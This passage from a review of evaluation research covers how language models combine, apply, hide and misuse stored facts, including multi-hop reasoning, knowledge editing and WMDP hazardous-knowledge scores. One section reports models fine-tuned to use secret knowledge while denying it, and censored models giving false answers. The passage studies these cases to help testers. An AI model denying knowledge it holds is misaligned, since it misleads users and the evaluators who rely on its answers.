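The other change was to make only one of the facts new. The researchers taught the Llama model invented facts, such as Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language being Scala, and then asked who created her favourite language. The model had learned about Scala's creator in its original training, but no document could have connected him with Nadia because she did not exist. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of two-hop questions correctly without writing out any steps. It knew the real-world fact only about 65% of the time, which limited its possible score.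 This is good evidence of latent reasoning, though the reasoning was rather unreliable.

Balesni and colleagues were surprised that one familiar fact made such a difference. They guessed that the original failure occurred because a model that learns "Russ is married to Hay" represents Hay in a form suited to writing the name but not to looking up another fact about Hay.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found that a small network trained from scratch on symbolic facts could know two facts and still fail to combine them. The network saw every fact on its own, but saw only some of them in two-hop chains. After long training, it could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in chains during training, even if the first had not. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance.

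The researchers traced this to a difference in what the layers do. When the network answers a single-hop question, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only turn that answer into output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, and the upper layers then have to look up a fact about it. They haven't learned to do that for facts that appeared in training only in isolation. Training the upper layers to look up these facts helped. So did a looped design, which sends the network's hidden states through the same layers a second time, so that the lower layers can look up the second fact with the bridge entity as their input.

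This would also explain the result with Scala. Text about a well-known programming language presumably mentions its creator in many contexts, so the model has had training examples that use that fact as a second step, but it had none for Hay's birthplace.

A larger experiment with invented people had a similar result. For *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) wrote biographies of 100,000 people, giving each a birthday, an employer, a friend, an enemy and several other attributes. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies. For one group of people, the training text also included combined facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. For the other group, it included only the separate biographies. A model with 97% accuracy on single facts correctly answered about 1% of two-hop questions about this second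 group.

The researchers tried nine ways of writing the additional training text. The best raised two-hop accuracy on unpractised questions to 76% for people in the group the text covered, but none raised it above 2% for the other group. The text helped a great deal when it left the friend unnamed, as the test questions did, but text that always named the friend did not help by itself. Three-hop accuracy stayed at 1 or 2% throughout. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models had learned associations about particular people rather than a general method of combining facts.

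They also argue that larger models would have the same failure, because adding weights cannot make up for text missing from the training data. This claim goes further than their evidence. Their largest model had 774 million weights, and the additional training text covered only friends and enemies. They also did not test whether long natural documents, which mention many related facts together, could provide the necessary practice. Recent commercial models have been trained on vast numbers of such documents.

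### Recent models combine more

Models of modest size can struggle with latent reasoning even when they do not need to recall facts. A later part of *Physics of Language Models* tested models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, trained on at least a trillion tokens of web text. Each model read three people's birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and then had to complete "Bob was born in the year of". With three years to choose from, a guess is right a third of the time, and no model reliably did better. The largest conventional models reached about 50%, but lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the facts from the question. None of these models had been further trained to act as an assistant.

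The strongest commercial models do much better. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions without writing out any steps. GPT-4, released in 2023, answered 9.7% and 3.9% of the same questions. One of the questions asked which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The facts in such a question are so unrelated that a model is unlikely to have seen the question and its answer together in training.

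Several things complicate the comparison. Gemini's figures come from prompts that added a count from 1 to 300 after the question, which gave the network more tokens to process before it replied but no information about the answer. Without the count, Gemini's scores were 46% and 18%. Google also offers no way to switch off the model's reasoning, so the tester prompted it to answer immediately and counted any visible reasoning as an error. There is still a small chance that unseen reasoning inflated the scores. The questions followed a limited number of templates, and the choice of facts affected the results. On a subset of two-hop questions about better-known facts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 52% instead of 31%, while Gemini dropped to 53%. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

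That last limit did not hold for long. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts, most of them questions he wrote that required chaining facts together. He ran each prompt at least 20 times on each model, and OpenAI's records showed no reasoning tokens in any reply. One series of questions began with a city. The model had to find the inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani then lengthened the chain by describing the city instead of naming it.

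| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The national capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol's at two or three. He describes the work as unsystematic, and Astra may have skipped some of the hops. But he made up the questions, so Astra is very unlikely to have memorised them, and its accuracy falls as the number of hops grows, as expected if it were working through them.

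Astra has a looped design, like the one that solved the problem in Zhang's small network. Subramani suspects that the loop caused Astra's improvement, since a second pass through the layers gives the model another chance to look up a fact. OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general intelligence. Nobody has settled the question by comparing looped and unlooped versions of the same large model.

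Chains of facts may also be an unusually hard test of latent reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding and other subjects, and rates each question's difficulty by how long a person would need to solve it. According to Subramani, early indications on this kind of scale were that Astra, with no written reasoning, could solve problems that would take a person about 30 minutes, compared with two or three minutes for earlier models. Yet Astra fails some multi-hop questions that a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes.

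The early experiments therefore show only that a model may be unable to combine facts without writing out the steps if those facts appeared rarely, or only in isolation, in its training data, not that language models in general are unable to. Specialised technical facts are more likely to have appeared this way than facts about famous scientists, so a strong score on multi-step trivia questions may overstate how well a model combines technical facts without writing out the steps.

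### Applying a rule to a case

A model can have all the relevant facts available and still reach the wrong conclusion because it misjudges which of them apply. *KLEAR*, the Korean evaluation study described earlier, isolates this failure with new questions that require the same knowledge as an existing question but make that knowledge harder to apply.

The study distinguishes four levels of application. To see how they differ, suppose a museum admits children under 12 free and charges members of school groups a fixed fee.

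- At the lowest level, the fact is the answer: at what age do visitors start to pay?
- At the next level, the question makes the match explicit: does a child of 10, who is under the age limit, have to pay?
- One level up, a single rule is relevant, but the model has to work out whether the case meets its condition: does a girl whose twelfth birthday is tomorrow have to pay?
- At the highest level, rules compete: does a boy of 10 who arrives with his school class enter free, or does he pay the group fee?

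To build the harder questions, the researchers had GPT-5.5 list the rules and facts behind an existing question and the knowledge a new question must not require. The model then wrote new questions within those limits. Automated checks and Korean annotators removed the faulty ones, leaving 287 of 1,964 candidates. The list was important because when the researchers left it out and only told the model to use the same knowledge, about a fifth of the candidates required other knowledge.

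For 30 of the original questions, the set includes new questions at both upper levels, which allows a direct comparison. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | One rule, condition to be judged | Competing rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.3 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3.5 | 76.7 | 58.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 65.0 | 56.7 |
| A.X K1 | 51.7 | 21.7 |
| K-EXAONE | 46.7 | 40.0 |
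| Solar Open | 38.3 | 23.3 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 33.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight models did worse when rules competed. The researchers sorted the errors of three Korean models (A.X K1, K-EXAONE and Solar Open) by cause. Failures to apply knowledge made up 37.3% of errors on the original questions, 60.0% on the questions with a single rule and 76.9% on those with competing rules. The models also made more errors when rules competed, so the number of these failures rose along with their share.

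In a more direct test, the researchers added three facts from the underlying list to the prompt and asked all 287 questions again. Every model except Aya Expanse now scored at least 83.3% on questions with a single rule, and between 62.7% and 94.3% on questions with competing rules. Adding statements about how the rules relate, such as which is the principle and which the exception, raised scores on the competing-rule questions by a further 2.9 to 15.3 points.

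The results for single rules do not fit easily with the sorting of errors. Solar Open answered only 41.0% of those questions correctly without help, so the three facts at least doubled its score. If it had already known the facts and misapplied them, repeating them should not have helped so much. GPT-5.4 sorted the errors by reading the models' written reasoning, and it may have classified some as misapplication when they came from missing knowledge. Alternatively, the three facts may have shown the models which rules were relevant, which is part of applying them. The errors that remained on questions with competing rules are better evidence that models fail to apply facts, because there the models had the facts and still chose wrongly.

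The failure rates do not estimate how often models misapply knowledge in general, partly because of how the researchers selected questions. They started from questions that at least two of the three Korean models had failed, and they discarded new questions that a small OpenAI model could answer. Both steps make the set harder than a typical sample and may favour particular weaknesses of those models. Multiple-choice questions about Korean law, culture and professional practice also differ from most practical tasks. The comparison between the two upper levels is more informative, since all the new questions went through the same selection, but it includes only 83 questions.

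### Defining a concept and misusing it

The rhyme scheme example at the beginning of this section comes from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o explained the scheme correctly, failed to follow it, and then recognised that its lines did not rhyme. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades that looked like prosperous settlements.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so an examiner can detect it with a few questions. The researchers call a set of questions a keystone if no person could answer all of them correctly while misunderstanding the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone correctly and still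 gets the concept wrong elsewhere. If models can do this, passing an exam designed for people does not establish that a model understands the subject.

The researchers treated a correct definition as a sign that a model understood a concept. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The models then had to judge whether examples fitted the concepts they had defined, write examples that met set conditions, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. They got 40% of both the writing and the editing tasks wrong.

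When judging examples, the models answered about 28% of the questions wrongly. The published failure rate is 55% because the researchers doubled the error rate to make 100% stand for guessing, which is right half the time on these yes-or-no questions. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that doubling makes the results look worse and makes them harder to interpret. It also halves the rates for writing and editing, which seems to be a mistake, since the researchers report scaling only the judging task.

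Its other objections are stronger. Students can memorise a definition without being able to use it, so a definition may not be a valid keystone even for people. The researchers did not give the tasks to people for comparison, and relied on examples to argue that someone who understood the concepts would not fail in the same way. They did test a more demanding keystone, which required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept. Models that passed did only modestly better on further examples.

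The experiment had no human comparison, so it cannot show that the models misunderstand concepts in ways no person would. For safety testing, it matters more that the models could define almost every concept, yet a tester who took those definitions as evidence of skill would have overestimated the models considerably. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of this error has probably changed.

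Some failures that look like misunderstanding may be failures of recall. In *Memorization ≠ Understanding*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ten small and medium-sized models on 500 invented events, such as a film director named Paxton presenting an idea to a producer and an actor. The models reproduced 76 to 87% of the training descriptions word for word, but correctly answered only 10 to 24% of questions about who had played which role. The researchers conclude that the models had memorised the text without understanding it. But many of these questions reverse the order of the training sentence, by describing what the director did and asking for his name, so the reversal curse may account for part of the failure. Practice with the question format raised the scores to between 16 and 31%, so unfamiliarity with the format also explains a little of it.

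### How much written reasoning helps

Models can combine facts much more reliably when they are allowed to write out their steps. The models that Balesni and colleagues trained went from chance to mostly correct answers. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 96.8% on chained questions, close to the 99.7% it scored on the single facts. Gemini 3 Pro was tested on the same chained questions in January 2026.

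The remaining gap can be larger in other tests. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured a gap of 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a model of the same generation that OpenAI had trained to reason in writing. For two DeepSeek models, the gap was 41% without such training and 31% with it. The models in each pair differ in more than their use of reasoning, and the researchers limited reasoning to 2,000 tokens per answer. Some of the remaining gap may also come from unreliable recall, which written reasoning reduces but does not eliminate.

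Failures of application are harder to eliminate. Seven of the eight models in KLEAR, all except Aya Expanse, had reasoning switched on throughout. Written reasoning therefore did not prevent the drop in accuracy when rules competed, or the errors that remained after the researchers supplied the facts. The study did not run the same models with reasoning off, so it cannot show how many other failures reasoning prevented.

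Mancoridis and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between models that reason in writing and models that don't. DeepSeek-R1, which does, failed 39% of the writing tasks after defining the concept correctly, and the related DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't, failed 38%. R1 was somewhat better than V3 at judging examples but worse at editing them, failing 52% of the editing tasks against V3's 36%. In a separate test, models produced examples of a concept and then judged whether those examples were valid. R1 contradicted itself less often than V3, and OpenAI's reasoning models did so less often than GPT-4o. Reasoning apparently made the models more consistent in how they used a concept, but not reliably more accurate.

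Better models may reduce this gap more than additional reasoning does. GPT-6.1 Sol lost no accuracy when rules competed, while other models did, even though they also reasoned in writing. The comparison used only 30 sets of matched questions, so it could have missed a small loss, but Sol also did about equally well at both levels across all 287 questions.

When a test allows written reasoning, a strong model's recall of single facts predicts reasonably well whether it can chain a few of them together. Recall predicts much less reliably whether the model will recognise which facts apply to a situation, so a test of that ability has to present such situations.

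## Facts a model uses but does not or cannot state

A model sometimes uses a fact that it does not state when asked. In the earlier example with 100 facts about bands, the model could use 10 facts that it failed to recall.

A model can fail to state a fact it uses because nobody ever wrote the fact down and the model inferred it from other material, because training taught the model not to state it, or because an edit to the model changed its answer to the direct question but not to other questions that depend on the fact. The cause affects whether rewording the question helps a tester. A model that has inferred a fact may state it if asked in another way, but a model trained to deny a fact may deny it however the question is worded.

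### Facts that nobody wrote down

Even if a developer deletes every sentence in the training data that states a dangerous fact, other documents may still imply it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could infer a fact from such hints, using harmless facts about cities.

Researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, meaning they trained the finished model further on a narrow set of examples. These gave distances and directions between the disguised cities and known ones, such as the 16,900 km from City 50337 to Sydney. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, and the researchers added noise to the distances, so no single example was enough to identify a disguised city.

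The team trained ten versions of the model, with about 5,000 examples per city, and then asked them about the code names. The prompts contained no distances, and the models wrote out no reasoning. On average, they named the right city 56% of the time. When they had to pick a common food in the city from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries, they gave the right one an average probability of 57%. The right food depends on which city it is, but the model doesn't have to name the city, so the question tests use. A model might favour French food whatever the city, so the researchers also asked the questions with the code names shuffled. The models did consistently better with the correct code names.

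The models probably inferred the city during training. When the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training it on them, it essentially failed the task, so it is unlikely to have worked out the city from remembered distances when asked.

The city task shows that a model can use a fact nobody wrote down, but not that it can use a fact it cannot state. The models could often name the city, and the averages do not show whether any model that failed to name it still chose the right food. Another task comes closer. Each model learned to predict the outputs of two arithmetic functions, such as x − 1 and 3x, with no label to show which function applied or that there were two. The models reproduced the mixture of outputs almost perfectly but did poorly, though better than the baseline, when asked to choose the two functions from a list. A tester who asked only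 that question would have underestimated what they had learned. However, predicting the outputs is a weak test of use, because the models had practised exactly that.

A task with biased coins had a similar result. The models were not very accurate when asked how often a coin landed heads. But for 30 of 32 models, the probabilities they assigned to the possible answers correctly showed whether they had trained on a coin that landed heads 70% or 80% of the time.

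Performance fell as the hidden facts became more complex. Models that had learned to predict a function's outputs could usually define it if it was as simple as adding 14, but they struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. They were only slightly better than the baseline at applying one learned function after another. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave both models. Even so, Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to infer the far more complex facts that matter for safety. They made that judgement more than two years ago, and current models are much stronger.

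Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the city and function tasks with Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. The model inferred almost nothing when they fine-tuned every layer, but did better when they fine-tuned only one. Training mainly made that layer add a vector (a list of numbers) that pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the text.

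Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector pushes the hidden states towards a concept the model already has, such as Tokyo. The rest of the network then processes the code name much as it would process "Tokyo", which would explain why the model can answer new questions about the city. If they are right, such a vector may not work for a fact unlike anything in the model's original training data.

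Models can also infer things about themselves. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) describes a model that learned to make risky financial choices from data with no mention of risk, and then called itself "risk-loving".

Such inferences can be wrong. Experiments on five models in *Generalization or Hallucination?* suggest that correct and false conclusions come from the same tendency to associate concepts, whether or not they are related. Suppose a model learns about several people who live in Lisbon, speak Portuguese and play the cello. It might correctly infer that another Lisbon resident speaks Portuguese, but wrongly infer that she plays the cello.

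Written reasoning can help a model reach facts that its training data imply but do not state. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) finds that fine-tuned models are often unreliable on such facts. Training them to reason at length in writing improved their answers, even on datasets that this training did not cover.

### Facts a model has learned not to state

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to act on a piece of knowledge and deny having it when asked. The first gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without writing the word. The second followed a coded instruction in its prompt, such as one to reply in three sentences, without revealing the instruction. The third gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender while denying knowing the user's gender.

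The researchers then checked that the models used their secrets. They asked the gender model new questions with two possible answers, where the right answer depended on the user's gender and the question gave no clue to it. They asked the word model for hints about a word of its choice, to see whether it would choose the secret one. They gave the instruction model coded instructions it had not seen in training. All three scored far above the original models, and about as well as an original model with the secret written in its prompt.

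Yet when asked directly, the gender model replied that it had no information about the user's gender. A tester who believed this would have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge, even though the knowledge was shaping its advice. Auditors could sometimes recover the secrets by other means, so the training had hidden the knowledge without removing it.

Some of the secrets are not good examples of stored facts. The coded instruction is in the prompt, so the model does not have to remember it. The gender model may have learned a general tendency to write for women, say, instead of the fact that the user is a woman, and it would be hard to tell which from its answers. Cywiński and colleagues also caution that a single round of fine-tuning may not resemble how secrets arise in commercial models, and that a longer conversation might have exposed these secrets. The experiment shows that a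 model can use knowledge and deny it, but not how often that happens without deliberate training.

Some released models hold back facts because their developers trained them to. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied open models that Chinese developers had trained to censor politically sensitive topics. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often gave false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but occasionally answered correctly, which suggests that they had the knowledge. The models were also good at judging whether their own answers were false.

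Switching on written reasoning did not make these models noticeably more honest, whereas in Calderon's tests it recovered many stored facts. A failure that reasoning does not correct might therefore be a sign of suppression, but 90 questions about one kind of censorship are limited evidence for this. The questions also cannot show how common suppression is, because the researchers started with a larger set and kept questions on which Qwen3's accuracy was low. The researchers did not test whether the models use the suppressed facts in tasks that do not ask about them.

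### Facts that an edit changes only in direct answers

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights to replace one fact with another, without retraining the whole model. For example, a developer might edit a model to name Rishi Sunak instead of Boris Johnson as the British prime minister. The model should then also give a different answer when asked who is married to the prime minister.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits spread in this way. In one item, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move the headquarters of the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The model must then name the city where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. The correct answer changes from Emeryville, where Andrew Stanton's employer Pixar is based, to Beijing, because Watt's employer is the University of Glasgow.

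The main tests used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and only chains whose original facts it could state. Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the multi-hop questions correctly. After editing with the MEMIT method, it stated 96.2% of the new facts but answered only 7.0% of the multi-hop questions correctly. Letting it reason in writing raised this to 11.8%. Zhong and colleagues gave credit if the model answered any of three wordings of a question correctly, so strict marking does not explain the low scores. They concluded that editing methods were "hard coding" new facts instead of integrating them with the rest of the model's knowledge.

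An edited model may keep using the old fact. In an example from *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025), an edit changes the citizenship of Eddie Mathews, an American baseball player, to British. Edited models state the new citizenship but still give Washington, D.C. as the capital of his country. The old fact seems to shape this answer even though the models no longer state it. MQuAKE's accuracy figures show that edited models rarely use the new fact, but not how often they use the old one, because the figures do not separate such answers from other errors.

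Yao and colleagues compared several newer editing methods on MQuAKE, using a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. The percentage of correct answers after editing, shown in the table, varied widely.

| Method | Single facts | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 86.8 | 17.6 |
| MEMIT | 76.3 | 11.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.1 | 10.1 |
| LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning | 66.0 | 27.6 |
| CaKE | 90.6 | 57.3 |

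AlphaEdit is newer than ROME and MEMIT but did worse than either. CaKE, the researchers' own method, trains the model to use each new fact. For example, a training text might pair the statement that Japan is coloured green with a question about the capital of the green country. CaKE's success fits the earlier finding by Zhang's team that a network has difficulty using a fact as the second step of a chain of reasoning if it was trained on that fact only in isolation.

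The size of the model matters too. In a Llama model with 70 billion weights, LoRA reached 53.2% on the multi-hop questions and CaKE reached 65.4%. On questions about real changes in the world, such as new heads of government, LoRA reached 90.6% and CaKE 94.6%. Edits therefore do not always fail to spread.

Yao and colleagues attribute this failure to edits that change only one or a few layers and so miss the parts of the network that combine facts. Two later studies tried to reach those parts. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that repeating a ROME edit in several layers of GPT-J raised accuracy on two-hop questions by at least 15.5 percentage points but made the edits less specific. The method in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) traces the connections that carry a fact through multi-step reasoning and then adjusts the weights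 along them, which also substantially improved multi-hop answers.

*CRANE* (2026) studies models that process images and write out their reasoning. It finds that editing these models can fail in ways that standard scores miss, because those scores ignore the written reasoning. Methods that keep the new facts in an external memory worked on the original question but often failed when the researchers reworded it or added another reasoning step.

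### Whether a correct answer proves use

A model can also answer correctly by a shortcut that does not use the fact. Evans writes that "often we do not know for sure" whether a model has reasoned its way to an answer or memorised it.

In the baseball example, the model may have learned a direct association between Mathews and Washington, perhaps from texts that mention both. It would then keep answering "Washington" after the edit without using his citizenship. Khandelwal and Pavlick's small Llama model seemed to use a direct association like this when it went straight from a film to its director's birth year.

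Changing the fact inside the network and checking whether the answer changes gives better evidence. Yao and colleagues asked unedited models questions such as "What is the official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" They then replaced the network's internal representation of France with that of China, which should change the answer to the renminbi if the model uses that representation. Across many such swaps, the answer changed as expected 85% of the time in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 97% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B. The models were evidently using the intermediate fact, such as the country, which the questions never named. But most of this work concerned facts that the models could also state, and outside testers often cannot make such changes to a commercial model.

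*PokeMQA* (2023) introduced a simpler safeguard, a measure that counts a multi-hop answer only if the model also gives every intermediate answer correctly. This excludes many lucky guesses, but also every case in which a model uses an intermediate fact that it fails to state.

### How often ordinary models do this

Researchers deliberately altered most of the models described so far. The best evidence from an unaltered model comes from *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (Meng, Mohammed and Monz, 2026), which gave Gemma 3 27B pairs of documents and asked questions that required both. One question asked what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The first document identified her as Shirley Temple, and the second gave her position, chief of protocol. The researchers also asked the model a separate question for each step.

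When everything was in English, the model got the first step wrong when asked it alone for 7% of the two-hop questions it answered correctly. The figure was 33% for questions in Chinese with at least one document in another language. The model did use the first document. Meng and colleagues had removed questions it could answer from one document, and they found the first document contributed at least a third of the two documents' combined influence on the answer. Adding other documents on similar topics lowered accuracy more than adding unrelated ones.

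How answers were marked may explain part of the higher figure. The model more often replied to Chinese questions in the wrong language when the documents were in other languages, and a correct name in the wrong language could count as an error. The experiment also tested facts given in the prompt, and a model might be better or worse at using facts from its weights that it cannot state.

There is little evidence about stored facts. Calderon and colleagues found very few facts that a model had apparently not stored but could state after written reasoning. They note that even these may be educated guesses, or stored facts that their tests missed. Strong models probably seldom need to infer encyclopedic facts, because they have already stored most of them. The result does not show how often models infer facts that no document states.

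The standard tests of combining facts cannot show whether a model uses facts it cannot state, because they exclude the cases where this might happen. The compositionality gap covers only questions whose parts the model answers correctly, and MQuAKE dropped every chain with an original fact that GPT-J could not recall. Both exclusions make sense for studying why models fail to combine what they know.

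## What multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge show

Open models now answer most of WMDP's biology questions correctly. In Meta's pre-release tests, its code-writing model CWM scored 78.1% on the 1,273 questions, and three open models from 2025 scored between 83.2% and 86.4%. Random guessing would score about 25%. Newer models probably score higher, but the test becomes less useful for comparing models as their scores approach 100%.

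### Scores near the ceiling

Meta also gave the four models harder tests. In BioLP-Bench, a model has to find the mistake that would make a laboratory procedure fail and describe it in its own words. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical problems in virology experiments. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | BioLP-Bench | VCT, text only |
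|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 | 76.5 | 15.9 | 27.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 | 73.3 | 25.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 | 65.9 | 12.5 | 25.7 |
| CWM | 78.1 | 64.6 | 17.7 | 23.8 |

Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b tied on WMDP biology, but on BioLP-Bench gpt-oss-120b found the mistake in 25% of the procedures and Maverick in 16%. Qwen3-Coder scored five points higher than CWM on WMDP but five points lower on BioLP-Bench. The margins of error are about two points on WMDP biology and three on BioLP-Bench, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The VCT figures are less certain, with margins of six to eight points, because Meta used only 101 questions.

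Item response theory, a method from educational testing, explains why a high score hides such differences. It gives each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. In the common two-parameter version, a model with ability θ answers correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

and its answer provides this much information about θ:

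I = a²P(1 − P).

An answer is most informative when P, the model's probability of answering correctly, is 0.5. At P = 0.98, P(1 − P) falls from 0.25 to about 0.02, so the answer is about a thirteenth as informative. Answers to questions that are much too hard are also uninformative. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) finds both too-easy and too-hard questions in a pool of 5,255 test questions, many of which reveal little about a given model. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) calls a question saturated once the three strongest models in a comparison all answer it correctly, and measures ability only on the remaining questions.

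A model that scores 86% on WMDP biology misses about 175 questions. Differences between strong models' scores now depend mostly on questions like these. Some may be hard and others badly written, and the total score does not distinguish between the two.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the two-parameter version to 29 models' answers on WMDP biology. Discrimination varied more between questions than on any of the five other safety benchmarks they studied, so a few questions provide most of the information about how models differ. They also suggest that WMDP biology is less prone to a ceiling than some of the other benchmarks, because no model had a safety score above 95%. This check cannot detect a ceiling on knowledge, because they count wrong answers as safe. To score above 95%, a model would have to miss more than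 95% of the questions, which is far worse than guessing.

When models' WMDP scores differ, the differences seem to reflect mainly general ability. *BenchMIRT* (2026), an analysis by the non-profit research institute Ai2, covers 100 open models and 16 benchmarks. Models with stronger general reasoning tended to give more correct answers on WMDP. The correlation was 0.89, which accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in scores. WMDP scores had no significant correlation with the safety measure that the analysis derived from the other benchmarks. All the models came out by March 2025, so the pattern may have changed.

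If it has not, a tester learns little from an ordinary model's WMDP score that a general reasoning test would not have predicted. The score is more useful for a model whose developer has tried to remove hazardous knowledge, because the two scores should then diverge.

### Answering without the question

Models can sometimes pick the right answer without seeing the question. Suppose a quiz shows only four options: strong winds, an earthquake, heavy marble, and soft soil that let the foundations sink further on one side. A reader might choose the last one because it is the longest and most specific.

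O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP biology. Three open models scored between 50% and 55% when they were shown the options without the questions. All three chose correctly on 405 questions, or 31.8% of the set. If they had guessed independently and at random, all three would have been right on only about 20.

Memorisation is another possible explanation, since WMDP became public in March 2024. But Llama 3.3 70B, which did best without the questions, reportedly has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023.

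O'Brien and colleagues labelled the 405 as shortcut questions and kept the other 868 as a "robust" set. Ordinary models do much worse on the robust set. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 72.4% on all the questions, 89.1% on the shortcut questions and 64.6% on the robust ones.

The robust set still includes questions that one or two of the three models got right from the options alone, without seeing the question. Subtracting the 405 from each model's total leaves correct answers on 27 to 34% of the robust questions, so some guesswork may remain.

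### A fill-in version, and what filtering changed

The researchers also turned 1,076 of the questions into a fill-in test, known as a cloze test. The model is given the question without the options, so it cannot compare them. Software calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. The researchers dropped 197 questions that make no sense without a list of options, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers.

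This format is considerably harder than the original. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 72.4% on the full set to 46.3%, while Tulu 3 8B fell from 69.6% to 49.8%, so the change of format affected which of the two models appeared to know more. The new format is still not quite a test of recall, because the model does not have to write the answer and a blind guess is right a quarter of the time.

A fill-in score can also be too low. A model may assign a low probability to the test writer's wording of an answer it could have given in other words, and nobody checks for this.

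O'Brien and colleagues built these tests to measure the effect of filtering, which removes hazardous material from the training data so that a model never learns it. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. The weak filter was the same in that stage, but in a short final stage it restored flagged documents that a classifier classified as harmless. Neither filter noticeably reduced the models' general knowledge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

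| Question set | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| 405 shortcut questions | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| 868 robust questions | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| 1,076 fill-in questions | 36.3 | About 25 | About 25 |

On the full set, the unfiltered model beat guessing by 27.8 points and the strongly filtered model by 14.9, so the filter seems to have removed a little under half of the measured knowledge. The proportion is almost the same on the robust set (18.2 points and 9.7). On the fill-in test, the filtered models did no better than chance, which suggests the filter removed nearly all of the knowledge.

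The fill-in result is probably closer to the truth. The filtered models scored 34 to 35% on the robust questions, about what Llama 3.3 scored without seeing the questions. But the filtered models may have kept some partial knowledge that helps only when there are options to compare.

Filtering out biology texts lowered scores on the shortcut questions by 17 to 24 points, compared with about nine on the robust questions. If models answered the shortcut questions only by tricks such as choosing the longest option, filtering should have made little difference, so some of these answers probably do draw on knowledge. In the quiz with the hidden question, someone who has read about the Leaning Tower of Pisa might recognise the soft soil. Leaving out all 405 questions may therefore discard some evidence of knowledge along with the guesswork.

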